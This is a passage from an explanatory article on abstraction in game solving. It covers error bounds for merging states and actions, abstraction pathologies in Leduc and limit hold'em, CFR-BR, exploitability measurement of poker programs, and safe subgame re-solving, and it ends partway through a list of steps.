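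The true gains are much smaller. Suppose the party's lifted strategy takes each road half the time. The party's best deviation is to take the better road and search the building where it never fails, which raises the capture probability to 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27, a gain of 0.023. The fugitive does best by hiding in the other building, which lowers the capture probability to 0.234, a gain of 0.013. The bounds are 12 and 28 times too large. The party's bound is larger than 0.27, the most it can win against this fugitive, so it rules out no possible gain.

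Some of this slack comes from the form of the bound. Adding 10 to every payoff in the second stage would not change how anyone should play, but it would raise W and increase the party's bound from 0.276 to 1.876. The length of the game matters more. If the reward at each step is at most 1, W grows with the number of steps left and the bound grows with the cube of the game's length. With reward and transition errors of 0.01 at every step, the bound is 1.5 for a five-step game, where a player's total reward is at most 5. For a twenty-step game the bound is 84, although the total reward is at most 20.

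Sandholm and Singh sketch an extension to endless games with a discount factor γ by cutting the game off after L steps. The part cut off adds at most γ^L/(1 − γ) to the deviation gain if rewards lie in an interval of length 1. At γ = 0.9, it takes 66 steps to push this below 0.01, which is long for a bound that grows with the cube of the horizon. Sandholm and Singh expected real deviation gains to be far below the bound and left measuring them to later work.

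### Building an abstraction to order

The bound can also be used to build an abstraction that meets a chosen tolerance. Sandholm and Singh's greedy algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step, it groups two actions if their rewards and transitions differ by less than the tolerance, then groups states in the same way. If every tolerance is zero, the abstraction is lossless. Sandholm and Singh also give an integer program that jointly optimises the grouping of states and actions within a step.

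Finding the smallest abstraction within a tolerance is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This holds even for games with two players, one state and one step, where only actions are abstracted. The proof uses a game in which an attacker picks one location to attack and each defender action protects a certain set of locations. Finding the fewest defender actions that together protect every location is the set cover problem, which is well known to be hard. The greedy algorithm is always fast, but its abstraction can be larger than the optimal one by any factor.

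Neither algorithm has to solve the game first. This is useful in general-sum games, where finding an equilibrium of even a single step can take exponential time. But both must examine every ground state, which is impossible for a game of 10^164 states unless its structure lets the analyst treat many states at once.

### The duality gap

Ishibashi and colleagues proved a bound for two-player zero-sum Markov games with a discount factor, in which the analyst merges states but keeps every action. They measure the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap. For a pair of strategies (π₁, π₂), this is the largest value, over all starting states s, of

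(best value player 1 can get from s against π₂) − (value of s to player 1 when player 2 responds best to π₁).

The gap is zero only at an equilibrium. For any one starting state, it equals the sum of the two players' deviation gains.

Their main criterion extends the one that Abel and colleagues used for single agents. An analyst may merge two states if, for every pair of actions by the two players, the equilibrium action values differ by at most ε. The duality gap of the lifted equilibrium is then at most 12ε/(1 − γ)³. The proof has four steps, shown here with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0001:

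1. The action values in the abstract game are within ε/(1 − γ) = 0.001 of the true equilibrium values. The argument is the same as for one agent.
2. Player 1 now responds as well as possible, in the ground game, to player 2's lifted strategy. That strategy is optimal for the abstract values, which are nearly correct, so player 1 can gain only a little at each step. The action values that player 1 achieves are within 2ε/(1 − γ)² = 0.02 of the equilibrium values.
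3. The abstract values are therefore within 3ε/(1 − γ)² = 0.03 of the values player 1 actually faces. Player 1's lifted strategy, which is best for the abstract values, loses at most twice that at each decision, or 6ε/(1 − γ)³ = 0.6 in total.
4. The same holds for player 2, and adding the two gains gives 1.2.

The second step already gives a much better bound. Its argument also shows that player 1 cannot raise the value more than 2ε/(1 − γ)² above the value of the game, and by symmetry player 2 cannot lower it more than the same amount below that value. The duality gap is the distance between these two extremes, so it is at most 4ε/(1 − γ)², which is 0.04 in the example instead of 1.2. The third step compares each player's best response with what the two lifted strategies earn against each other, but those earnings cancel when the two players' gains are added, so they don't need to be estimated.

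The improved bound is twice the single-agent bound. So when only states are merged, an opponent need not make the bound much worse, as long as the merged states agree for every action the opponent might take.

### Markov Soccer

Ishibashi and colleagues tested the method on Markov Soccer, a one-on-one game on a four-by-five grid. Each player moves up, down, left or right or stands still. Both choose at once, and the moves take effect in random order. A ball carrier who runs into the other player loses the ball. A player who carries the ball into the goal gets a reward of 1, and the opponent gets −1. One player can be in any of the 20 cells, the other in any of the remaining 19, and either can have the ball, which makes 760 states.

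They first solved the full game with a million steps of minimax Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that solves a small zero-sum game in each state. They then merged states greedily and solved the smaller game. The number of states fell almost linearly as ε rose, from 760 at ε = 0 to a single state at ε = 2. For ε below 0.6, the duality gap stayed close to that of the full-game solution, which converged to zero. Above 0.6, the gap was much larger. Players often repeated the same moves without making progress, and an opponent who could use all 760 states could easily exploit this.

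Within the useful range of ε, abstraction removes only a modest share of the states. If the number of states falls linearly with ε, about 530 remain at ε = 0.6. The gap is an estimate, because Ishibashi and colleagues used Q-learning to find the best responses too.

At ε = 0.2, the published bound on the gap is 2,400 and the improved bound is 80. The gap in Markov Soccer cannot exceed 2, so neither bound explains the good results there.

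Ishibashi and colleagues also extended the three other criteria of Abel and colleagues. The table shows the bounds for a game with as many states and actions as Markov Soccer, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1. The gap in such a game is at most 10, so a bound above 10 is uninformative. The last two rows assume the most favourable constants.

| What merged states share, within ε | Bound on the duality gap | Largest informative ε |
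|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium action values, improved bound | 400ε | 0.025 |
| Equilibrium action values, published bound | 12,000ε | 0.0008 |
| Rewards and transition probabilities | 2.7 million × ε | 0.000004 |
| Proportions of action values (multinomial) | 3 million × ε | 0.000003 |
| Proportions of action values (Boltzmann) | 1.5 × 10^14 × ε | 7 × 10^−14 |

As with a single agent, similarity of rewards and transition probabilities is the only criterion for merging states that does not require solving the full problem first, and it allows merging only states that are almost identical.

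### Errors in a game tree

In games of hidden information, payoffs usually come at the end, so the analyst compares endings instead of step-by-step rewards. Kroer and Sandholm developed a series of error bounds for extensive-form games, beginning in 2014 with abstractions that have perfect recall. They match each branch of the ground game, down to its endings, with a branch of the abstract game, then carry the differences back up the tree.

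The payoff error at an ending is the difference between its true and abstract payoffs. At a chance move, it is the probability-weighted average of the errors of the outcomes. At a player's move, it is the largest error among the actions, because the player might choose any of them. A payoff difference of 10 that occurs once in a hundred deals therefore counts as 0.1, and the payoff error does not grow with the number of moves.

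Errors in probability do add up from level to level. Where chance moves, the error is the difference between the true and abstract probabilities of the outcomes. Where a player moves, it is the difference in how likely the player is to be at each position in the information set, as far as chance determines this. In the version that Kroer and Sandholm use for continuous actions, the deviation gain is at most

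2 × (payoff error) + M × (errors at the player's own levels) + 2M × (errors at chance levels),

where M is the largest payoff in the game.

In the search example, the payoff error is 0.05 after the party arrives in time and zero otherwise. The party arrives in time with probability at most 0.54, so the error at the start is 0.027. The chance error is 0.04 and the largest payoff is 1, so the same arithmetic gives a bound of 2 × 0.027 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.134 for either player. This is less than half the bound from the Markov-game theorem but almost six times the party's true gain of 0.023.

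### Similar payoffs are not enough

These bounds also require the matched endings to have the same history of other players' decisions in the abstract game. Kroer and Sandholm's *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* gives two examples of what can go wrong otherwise.

In a version of the first example with payoffs in dollars, player 1 sees the result of a coin toss and goes left or right. Player 2 then decides whether player 1 gets $10 or nothing. Player 2, who has only a cent at stake, earns it by letting player 1 have the $10 after heads and left or tails and right, and by refusing after the other two combinations. Player 1 can therefore get $10 every time by going left on heads and right on tails.

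Now suppose the analyst merges heads and tails for player 1. Payoffs at matching endings differ by at most a cent, but player 1 must play the same way after both results and gets $5 on average. The loss is $5 however small player 2's stake becomes. The payoff comparison does not reflect that player 2 still sees the coin and behaves differently after each result.

The first example depends on player 2 being almost indifferent, but the second does not, because it is zero-sum. Chance deals one of four cards with equal probability. Player 1 sees the card, and player 2 learns only whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Player 1 can end the game, in which case player 2 loses a tiny amount ε on cards 1 and 4 and wins ε on cards 2 and 3. Otherwise player 2 must guess "left" or "right", winning 1 if correct and losing 1 if wrong. "Left" is correct for cards 2 and 4, and "right" for cards 1 and 3.

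Each of player 2's information sets contains one card of each type, with identical payoffs, so merging them produces no payoff error. The merged game has an equilibrium in which player 2 guesses at random, player 1 ends the game on cards 1 and 4, and player 2 loses ε/2 on average. In the ground game, player 2 can work out the card, because player 1 asks for a guess only on cards 2 and 3 and player 2 knows which pair the card belongs to. Guessing correctly every time earns (1 − ε)/2, so the merge lowers player 2's payoff by half a unit.

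The same thing can happen whenever an analyst groups private information by payoff. An opponent who can still tell the merged situations apart will act differently in them, and the player who can't tell them apart can no longer use the information in those actions.

### Continuous actions

Kroer and Sandholm's discretization result applies when players or chance can choose any number in an interval, such as a bid, a bet or the power of a jamming signal. The analyst selects a finite grid of points in each interval and assigns each remaining number to one of them. The rest of the game must have the same structure whatever number a player chooses, though payoffs and chance probabilities can depend on the number. The opponent must also either see the choice or learn nothing about it, so that the information sets match across choices. After solving the finite game, a player uses only the grid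 points and treats any other move as the point assigned to it.

Suppose actions lie in an interval of length 1, and moving an action by a distance d changes the payoff by at most d. With m evenly spaced points, every action is within 1/(2m) of a point, so the payoff error is at most 1/(2m) and a player can gain at most 1/m by deviating from the small game's solution. With ten points, the gain is at most 0.1. If a single line of play contains six such choices, their errors add up, so the same bound requires 60 points for each choice, or about 47 billion combinations.

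Kroer and Sandholm show that evenly spaced points minimise the bound when errors grow linearly with distance and chance picks uniformly from its intervals. When errors grow with distance in a piecewise linear way, they give an integer program that finds the best points. Planning the points in advance matters more in continuous games than in finite ones, because checking a strategy afterwards is not feasible in most continuous games.

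The guarantee requires payoffs to change gradually. In a sealed-bid auction, a slightly higher bid can change who gets the item, so two nearly equal bids can have payoffs that differ by the item's full value. Adding more points does not remove this error.

### What changes when players forget

The error from an abstraction with imperfect recall is harder to bound, because when a player forgets, their own earlier choices can affect which of the merged situations they are likely to be in. Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, prove a bound for a restricted class of these abstractions. The endings of any two merged information sets must pair up so that, in the abstract game, both paths have the same moves by the other players and the same moves by the player after the merged sets. The player may therefore forget their own earlier moves, but not what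 opponents did.

The bound uses the payoff and probability errors described above, with two changes. First, the analyst may rescale payoffs before comparing them. If two situations differ only in that one has stakes a hundred times larger, they call for the same strategy, so merging them adds no error. Second, the payoff error is counted once for each decision the player makes along a line of play. With a payoff error of 0.05 and four decisions, it contributes up to 0.4 to the bound, compared with 0.1 under perfect recall.

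An example from the same work shows that small errors in probability can matter more than visible differences in payoff. If two matched situations differ in payoff by 1 on an outcome with probability one half, the payoff error is 0.5. If two chance probabilities are each off by 0.1 and the largest payoff is 10, the probability error is 0.2 × 10 = 2.

Lanctot and colleagues had earlier proved a bound for running CFR on a narrower class of games. The bound grew with the total number of information sets and used the largest payoff difference at any ending. By that measure, a pair of aces differs as much from a pair of kings as from a pair of twos, because in each case the winner changes against at least one opposing hand. Kroer and Sandholm weight the differences by probability, so aces are much closer to kings than to twos.

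Their theorem also applies to strategies that have low regret at each information set, not only to exact equilibria. Finding an equilibrium of an imperfect-recall game is NP-hard even in the two-player zero-sum case, but CFR can reduce regret in games of this class. The theorem therefore justifies using CFR on a restricted set of abstractions that CFR's original convergence proof does not cover.

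Choosing which information sets to merge at one level to minimize the bound is a clustering problem, where the distance between two information sets is how much merging them raises the bound. If payoffs are on the same scale everywhere, these distances form a metric, and a fast algorithm can find a clustering within a factor of two of the best. This gives bucketing a theoretical basis, though the distance differs from those used in poker programs. Finding the best abstraction is again NP-complete, even for a single player and a tree two levels deep.

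### Which games the bounds cover

In experiments on a small poker game played with dice, Kroer and Sandholm found that the imperfect-recall bound was between about one and a hundred times the regret measured once CFR had converged. A bound a hundred times too large is usually not useful because it exceeds the stakes of the game.

Their unified framework replaces the bound with an exact formula. It compares the ground game with a version of the abstract game that restores perfect recall, then compares that version with the abstract game itself, and adds up the differences in payoffs and in the probabilities of reaching each position. It does not require matched endings to share the same history of decisions, so it covers both counterexamples and correctly assigns them large errors. It is also the first result to cover approximate equilibria of the abstract game, which matters in practice because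 solvers of large games almost always stop at an approximation. If the abstract strategies are within 0.01 of equilibrium, that 0.01 is added to the abstraction error.

However, using the formula requires the deviating player's best response in the ground game. Anyone who can compute that can also measure the deviation gain directly, as researchers did for limit hold'em. An analyst can use the formula to explain where an error came from, but not to predict whether a planned abstraction will be good. Bounds that don't need a best response again require the condition on histories.

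Kroer and Sandholm point out that the best card abstractions for poker do not meet that condition. It requires the opponent's hand to fall into the same sequence of buckets along every pair of matched paths, and clustering hands by strength does not ensure this. The theory does not cover the potential-aware method with imperfect recall, the clustering methods that Johanson and colleagues tested, or the abstraction in the champion no-limit program of Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm, and none of them has a proved limit on how much its strategies can lose in the full game.

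Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý (2017), in *An Algorithm for Constructing and Solving Imperfect Recall Abstractions of Large Extensive-Form Games*, alternate between solving an abstract game and refining it, instead of fixing the abstraction in advance. According to Kroer and Sandholm, methods of this kind have convergence guarantees but do not bound the loss of a strategy computed in an abstraction of limited size. An analyst can therefore reduce the loss by continuing to refine the abstraction, but cannot know beforehand how large it will have to become. If memory runs out first, there is no guarantee for the strategy computed so far.

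## Why a finer model can give a worse strategy

Adding detail to an abstract game can make its solution more exploitable in the ground game. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed this and calls such cases abstraction pathologies. Poker researchers had no useful bound for the abstractions in their programs, so they had assumed that a more detailed abstract game would give a stronger strategy. Competition results seemed to confirm this assumption, because roughly every year the winner was the team that had solved the largest abstract game.

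### What the assumption claims

One abstraction refines another if it keeps every distinction and every action of the coarser one. A player with the finer abstraction can still use every strategy that the coarser one allowed, so it is tempting to conclude that the result cannot get worse. Waugh and colleagues turned this idea into precise claims, which they call monotonicity properties:

- **Strong monotonicity:** every equilibrium strategy of the finer game is at most as exploitable in the ground game as every equilibrium strategy of the coarser one.
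- **Weak monotonicity:** the least exploitable equilibrium strategy of the finer game is at most as exploitable as the least exploitable one of the coarser game.
- **Player monotonicity:** the claim holds when the analyst refines only the player's own view and leaves the opponent's alone.
- **Opponent monotonicity:** the claim holds when the analyst refines only the opponent's view.

Player and opponent monotonicity each have a strong and a weak form. Program designers needed the strong form, because a solver returns one equilibrium without showing how it compares with the others. Waugh and colleagues found counterexamples to every form.

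### Leduc hold'em

The experiments used Leduc hold'em because it is small enough for exact measurement. It is a six-card game with one private card per player and one public card. Each player starts by putting one chip in the pot, and equal hands split the pot. Player 1 acts first in both rounds, which is a disadvantage. In the limit version, bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two bets or raises per round.

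Waugh and colleagues measure exploitability in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the two-chip bet. A player who always folds is exploitable by 500 millibets per hand, averaged over the two seats.

Their labels name the player's view first and the opponent's second. A full stop separates private cards that a player can tell apart. J.Q.K distinguishes all three, JQ.K merges the jack and the queen, J.QK merges the queen and the king, and JQK merges everything. In all four views, the player learns from the public card only whether it makes a pair. FULL is the unabstracted game. For each pair of views, Waugh and colleagues computed one equilibrium of the abstract game and then the exploitability of player 1's strategy in the real game. A dash means they give no result for that pair of views.

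| Player's view | Opponent JQK | Opponent J.QK | Opponent JQ.K | Opponent J.Q.K | Opponent FULL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JQK | 755.8 | – | – | – | 219.3 |
| J.QK | – | 440.6 | – | – | 126.3 |
| JQ.K | – | – | 272.2 | 274.1 | 69.0 |
| J.Q.K | – | – | 401.3 | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| FULL | 459.5 | 345.7 | 348.9 | 491.0 | 0 |

In the last column, where the opponent is unabstracted, more detail for the player always helps. In the other columns, it does not always help. When both players merge the jack and the queen, the strategy is exploitable by 272.2 millibets. Separating those cards for both players raises this to 359.9, and separating them for player 1 alone raises it to 401.3. An unabstracted player who trains against an opponent with the J.QK view is exploitable by 345.7, six times as much as a player with the coarser J.Q.K view who trains against an unabstracted opponent. If the unabstracted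 player's opponent is refined from J.QK to J.Q.K, the player's exploitability rises to 491.0.

Some of this could be because the solver happened to find a bad equilibrium, so Waugh and colleagues also computed the least exploitable equilibrium of each abstract game. For FULL against J.QK, this lowered exploitability from 345.7 to 232.9, which is still worse than the 219.3 of a player who trains against an unabstracted opponent without knowing their own card in the first round. The best equilibrium with J.Q.K for both players was exploitable by 357.7, so the weak version of the assumption fails too. Some best-equilibrium figures are much lower in Waugh's master's thesis from the same year, but the paper's table corrects errors in the version first published. In both the thesis and the paper, the best equilibrium is less exploitable when both players use JQ.K than when both use J.Q.K.

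### Adding bets

Adding actions to a model can also make the resulting strategy worse. In a no-limit version of Leduc hold'em, each player had 12 chips and 12 possible bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all-in. Waugh and colleagues restricted the players to menus drawn from half-pot, pot, double-pot and all-in bets. When both players could only go all-in, the strategy was exploitable by 238.0 millibets (here thousandths of one chip). Adding a pot-sized bet for player 1 raised this to 246.2, and adding it for both players raised it to 373.3. With all four bets for both players, the largest menu, exploitability fell to 94.0.

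A player who could bet only all-in and trained against an unabstracted opponent was exploitable by 5.7 millibets. A player who had every bet available but trained against an opponent who could bet only all-in was exploitable by 247.7 millibets. In this game, nearly all the exploitability came from leaving out some of the opponent's bets.

### A strategy tuned to the wrong opponent

For example, in a small payoff table, the row player chooses A or B, the opponent chooses a column, and each entry is what the row player wins.

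| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player should choose B with probability 8/9, which guarantees about 5.33 on average. Suppose a model gives the opponent only columns a and b. Any strategy that chooses B with probability at least 5/8 then guarantees 7 in the model, so the model has many equilibria, including the full game's optimal strategy. Even the worst of them guarantees 3.75 in the full game.

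Now the analyst refines the model by adding column c. This column gives the row player a higher payoff for choosing A, so the equilibrium moves to a single point where B has probability 6/11. This strategy guarantees 6.36 in the model, but in the full game the row player gets only 3.27 if the opponent chooses d. The correct strategy is no longer an equilibrium of the model, because its advantage is protection against d, which the model still omits.

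Giving the player more actions can do even more harm. If the model allows only row B and column c, the solution is B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If the analyst then adds row A, the solver always plays A, because A yields 8 against c. In the full game, the opponent responds with d, and the row player gets 0.

An equilibrium strategy is a best response to the opponent in the model, so a player with new options will use them to exploit that opponent's limitations. In Leduc hold'em, an opponent with the J.QK view must bet a queen and a king the same way before the public card appears. A well-informed player can profit from this in the model, but a real opponent plays the two cards differently.

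Running a solver for longer can also give a worse strategy. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found that as CFR kept improving a strategy in an abstract version of limit hold'em, the strategy's exploitability in the full game first fell and then slowly rose. They compare this to overfitting, where a model fits its training data more closely but does worse on new data. With a ten-bucket abstraction, exploitability fell to 277 thousandths of a big blind after about 45 minutes and later rose to 305.

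They also found that solving a slightly wrong game could help. When they added 7 per cent to the winner's payoff, the solution's exploitability in the real game fell slightly, from 267.2 to 261.4 thousandths. They tentatively suggest that the change hides some of the errors from abstraction.

### The safe case

Waugh and colleagues proved that refining the player's view never hurts if the opponent keeps the whole game. Let v be the value of the ground game to the player. Let F be the set of strategies available with the finer abstraction and C the set available with the coarser one, so that F contains all of C. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is one with the highest worst-case payoff among those available. Because the opponent is unrestricted, the worst case in the model is also the worst case in reality. Therefore

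v − (exploitability with F) = the highest worst-case payoff in F
≥ the highest worst-case payoff in C = v − (exploitability with C).

The inequality holds because the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so exploitability with F is at most exploitability with C. If the model restricts the opponent, the worst case it computes is too optimistic and the first equality fails. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) notes that the theorem requires the analyst to abstract only one player's information sets.

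The proof also shows that the player's strategy is the least exploitable one the abstraction can express. But storing an unabstracted opponent's strategy usually takes far too much memory. In limit hold'em, ordinary CFR would need 140 terabytes for the opponent alone, even after merging hands that differ only by suit. Finding the best equilibrium of an abstract game, as Waugh and colleagues did for Leduc hold'em, requires solving a linear program about as large.

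### CFR-BR

*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) introduced CFR-BR, an algorithm that trains a player against an unabstracted opponent without storing the opponent's strategy. The player uses CFR within an abstraction, and on each pass the opponent plays a best response ("BR") to the player's current strategy. A best response never has positive regret, so the usual convergence proof still applies, and the algorithm doesn't need to keep a running record of the opponent's regrets.

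A complete best response in limit hold'em is too large to store and took 76 processor-days to compute, so Johanson and colleagues split the game in two. In the early betting rounds, which they call the trunk, the opponent keeps an ordinary CFR strategy. On each pass, the algorithm draws the next public cards at random, computes a best response only for the part of the game after those cards, updates the player's strategy and discards the response. The opponent's strategy takes about one gigabyte of memory when the trunk is the first two betting rounds.

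The first test of CFR-BR used a two-round game with 94 million information sets, small enough to also run ordinary CFR with an unabstracted opponent. Both methods reached an exploitability of about 81 thousandths of a big blind, while CFR with both players abstracted reached 144. The next test used limit hold'em.

| Abstraction | Information sets | Exploitability with CFR | Exploitability with CFR-BR |
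|---|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets per round, perfect recall | 57 million | 305.0 | 92.6 |
| 9,000 buckets, imperfect recall | 57 million | 289.3 | 60.7 |
| The 2011 competition program Hyperborean | 5.8 billion | 104.4 | 41.2 |

In a later paper, Johanson and colleagues wrote that CFR-BR cuts exploitability to as little as a third, but in the second row it falls to about a fifth. These abstractions contained much better strategies than the ones CFR found. With CFR-BR, a two-bucket abstraction with 96,056 information sets reached an exploitability of 218.5, which is lower than CFR's exploitability with ten buckets and about 600 times as many information sets.

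The proof for CFR-BR covers only perfect recall, although the algorithm also worked well with imperfect recall. CFR-BR has to traverse the real game repeatedly, which may be impossible in games that ordinary CFR can handle through abstraction. In the first two abstractions, its strategies also lost to the CFR strategies by roughly 17 to 26 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

CFR-BR lets researchers judge an abstraction separately from the equilibrium that a solver happens to find in it. Among the twelve card abstractions that Johanson and colleagues compared, the three least exploitable under CFR-BR were also the top three in matches, in the same order, while exploitability under ordinary CFR gave a different ranking. Many researchers still measure the lifted equilibrium directly, so their results depend on both the quality of the groups and how the solver used them. For example, *Abstraction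 Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) used a large language model to choose the features for grouping hands. On two hold'em endgames, its lifted strategies were up to 62 per cent less exploitable than those based on expected hand strength, and the advantage grew with the number of buckets.

### Different detail for each player

Waugh and colleagues expected pathologies to be common in larger poker games too. Once researchers could compute exploitability in full limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues (2011) tested four abstraction methods at several sizes and found that, within each method, larger abstractions produced less exploitable strategies. Two of the comparisons were strict refinements. However, they gave both players the same abstraction throughout. The theory still doesn't guarantee that refinement helps, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) repeats the warning that even a strictly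 finer abstraction may not.

Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, varied the two players' abstractions separately. They solved limit hold'em with 5, 8 or 12 buckets per round for each player, and used CFR-BR for an unabstracted opponent. Each cell below gives exploitability, with average winnings against the nine strategies trained against abstracted opponents in brackets. Both are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

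| Player's buckets | Opponent 5 | Opponent 8 | Opponent 12 | Opponent unabstracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 317 (−16) | 283 (−17) | 234 (−20) | 122 (−38) |
| 8 | 380 (+1) | 313 (0) | 256 (−2) | 101 (−23) |
| 12 | 436 (+19) | 379 (+19) | 289 (+16) | 87 (−12) |

Modelling the opponent in more detail makes the strategy less exploitable, but it also wins less. Modelling the player in more detail makes the strategy win more but also makes it more exploitable, except in the last column, where the theorem applies and exploitability falls. When one side has 12 buckets and the other has 5, the solver needs 2,424 megabytes, whichever side has the 12. Giving them to the opponent produces a strategy that is exploitable by 234 and loses 20 a hand on average, while giving them to the player produces one that is exploitable by 436 and wins 19.

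Bard and colleagues describe these results as the first abstraction pathologies outside toy poker, because a player with 5 or 8 buckets facing a 12-bucket opponent is less exploitable than one with 12. They use the term slightly more loosely than usual, since their 12 buckets do not strictly refine the 5 or the 8. Unequal views also take more computing time, because each arrangement requires a separate run, while one run with a shared view gives both players' strategies.

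A finer model can also fail for lack of data. Bard and colleagues used records of a flawed opponent's play to build counter-strategies to it. The opponent used eight buckets, but with 10,000 or 100,000 recorded hands, a five-bucket model of it gave better results than an eight-bucket one. The finer model spread the observations too thinly. It caught up at about a million hands and was ahead at ten million.

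### Why the less exploitable program can lose

Exploitability measures how much a strategy can lose to an opponent who responds perfectly, but most competition programs play a fixed strategy and profit from others' mistakes without looking for weaknesses. PULPO, which won the 2010 contest for the highest total winnings, was exploitable by 399 thousandths of a big blind, while another entrant, Hyperborean, was exploitable by 135.

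In *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games*, Waugh (2009) ran a tournament among 25 Leduc hold'em strategies. The correlation between exploitability and final rank was only 0.15 when strategies were ranked by average winnings, and 0.30 when the weakest strategy dropped out after each round. The exact equilibrium never lost a match and won the elimination contest, but it came fourth on average winnings because other strategies won more from the weak ones. Similarly, an equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even on average, even against weak opponents.

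In poker, unlike rock-paper-scissors, some ways of playing are mistakes. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Waugh proposed measuring such mistakes by a strategy's domination value, which is how far it falls short of the value of the game against the equilibrium opponent that does best against it. An equilibrium opponent gains from a player's mistakes but does not adapt to the player's other weaknesses. Domination value had a correlation of 0.84 with rank by average winnings and 0.87 with rank by elimination.

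This helps explain why more detail in the player's own view helps it win matches. The five strategies that did not distinguish between private cards in the first round had the five highest domination values and finished in the last five places. One of them was among the least exploitable in the tournament because it had trained against an unabstracted opponent. Waugh found that a finer abstraction can raise domination value, so domination value is not a safe guide to refinement either.

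Match results alone may also fail to show which abstraction is best, because program A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. Bard and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the opponents a designer expects. If the worst case would mean injuries or deaths, they suggest giving the modelled opponent a fine-grained view. If opponents are unlikely to find the worst case, a fine-grained view for the player may do better in practice.

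## Refining the model during play and doing without a fixed one

The leading no-limit poker programs in the 2016 competition were closely matched. Slumbot lost to the winner, Baby Tartanian8, by 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the third program, Act1, lost to the other two by an average of 17 thousandths. All three solved a fixed abstract game before play and then looked up their moves in the solution. Nobody knew how far any of them was from equilibrium, because an exact best response can't be computed in a game as large as the full one.

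### How much the fixed models gave away

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a cheap way to measure part of a program's exploitability. Their method, local best response, plays against the program and can look up its betting probabilities. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, treat every pair of cards the program might hold as equally likely.
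2. After each move by the program, multiply the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would make that move with it, then rescale.
3. For each possible bet, calculate how often the program would fold. If it would not fold, calculate the chance of winning when both players check from then on.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected profit, or fold if none is positive.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, and the method's hand wins 55 per cent of the time against the hands the program may hold. Checking is then worth 55 chips. Suppose also that the program would fold 40 per cent of the time to a bet of 100, and that the method would win 45 per cent of the time against the remaining hands. Betting is then worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 200 − 0.55 × 100) = 61 chips, so the method bets.

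Local best response looks only one bet ahead, so a perfect opponent would usually win more. But it plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The table gives these winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The last column is for a program that merges no cards but models only pot-sized and all-in bets.

| Moves open to local best response | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | No cards merged |
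|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call only | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, in the last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Also 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750. Each competition program lost more than four times as much in its worst result, and even an opponent that never raised won hundreds against these programs.

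Most of this loss came from merging cards. Hyperborean 2014 still lost 4,789 when local best response used only bets from its menu, so it had no unlisted bets to interpret. Keeping all the cards distinct did not solve the problem, because it left memory for only a few bet sizes. A perfect opponent limited to those sizes could win only 90, but local best response won 2,403 once it could use others. Randomised translation of the other sizes reduced this only to 1,981.

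No human opponent could look up a program's probabilities, so the test figures describe a worst case that would rarely arise in matches. A low or negative result also proves little, since local best response lost 536 to a program that a perfect opponent could beat. Lisý and Bowling nevertheless concluded that coming close to equilibrium in no-limit hold'em would take a substantially different approach.

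### Why part of a game cannot be solved alone

A program can avoid a coarse model by waiting until play reaches some part of the game and then solving that part in detail. Chess programs do this routinely, because the best move depends only on the position on the board. In games with hidden information, the best strategy also depends on what the opponent could have gained in other parts of the game.

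*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin game. Player 1 sees whether the coin lands heads or tails, then either sells it or plays. Selling earns player 1 $0.50 if the coin landed heads and costs $0.50 if it landed tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses the side. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

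Player 2 should guess heads 25 per cent of the time. Playing is then worth 0.50 to player 1 with heads and −0.50 with tails, the same as selling, so player 1 averages zero. If the two selling prices are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75 per cent of the time, even though the guessing part of the game is unchanged. The right frequency therefore cannot be worked out from that part alone.

### Safe re-solving

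Suppose player 2 already has a rough strategy for the whole game, which poker researchers call a blueprint. Under this blueprint, after player 1 plays, player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits, which gives player 1 a dollar. Player 1 can exploit this by selling heads and playing tails, for an average of $0.50.

One repair is to assume that player 1 also followed the blueprint. Researchers call this unsafe solving, because it can leave a player worse off than following the blueprint would. Suppose the blueprint has player 1 play 75 per cent of heads and 50 per cent of tails. Then 60 per cent of the coins that player 2 faces are heads, so player 2 would always guess heads. Player 1 can then average 0.75 by selling every head and playing every tail.

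Re-solving, a method by Burch, Johanson and Bowling, removes the assumption. It has four steps:

1. For each thing player 1 might privately know, calculate the most that player 1 could earn in this part of the game against the blueprint. Here that is 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails.
2. Build a small game in which player 1 receives heads or tails with the probabilities set by chance and player 2's own earlier moves. Player 1's earlier choices do not count.
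3. Let player 1 either take the amount from step 1 or enter the guessing part.
4. Solve this small game and use player 2's side of the solution.

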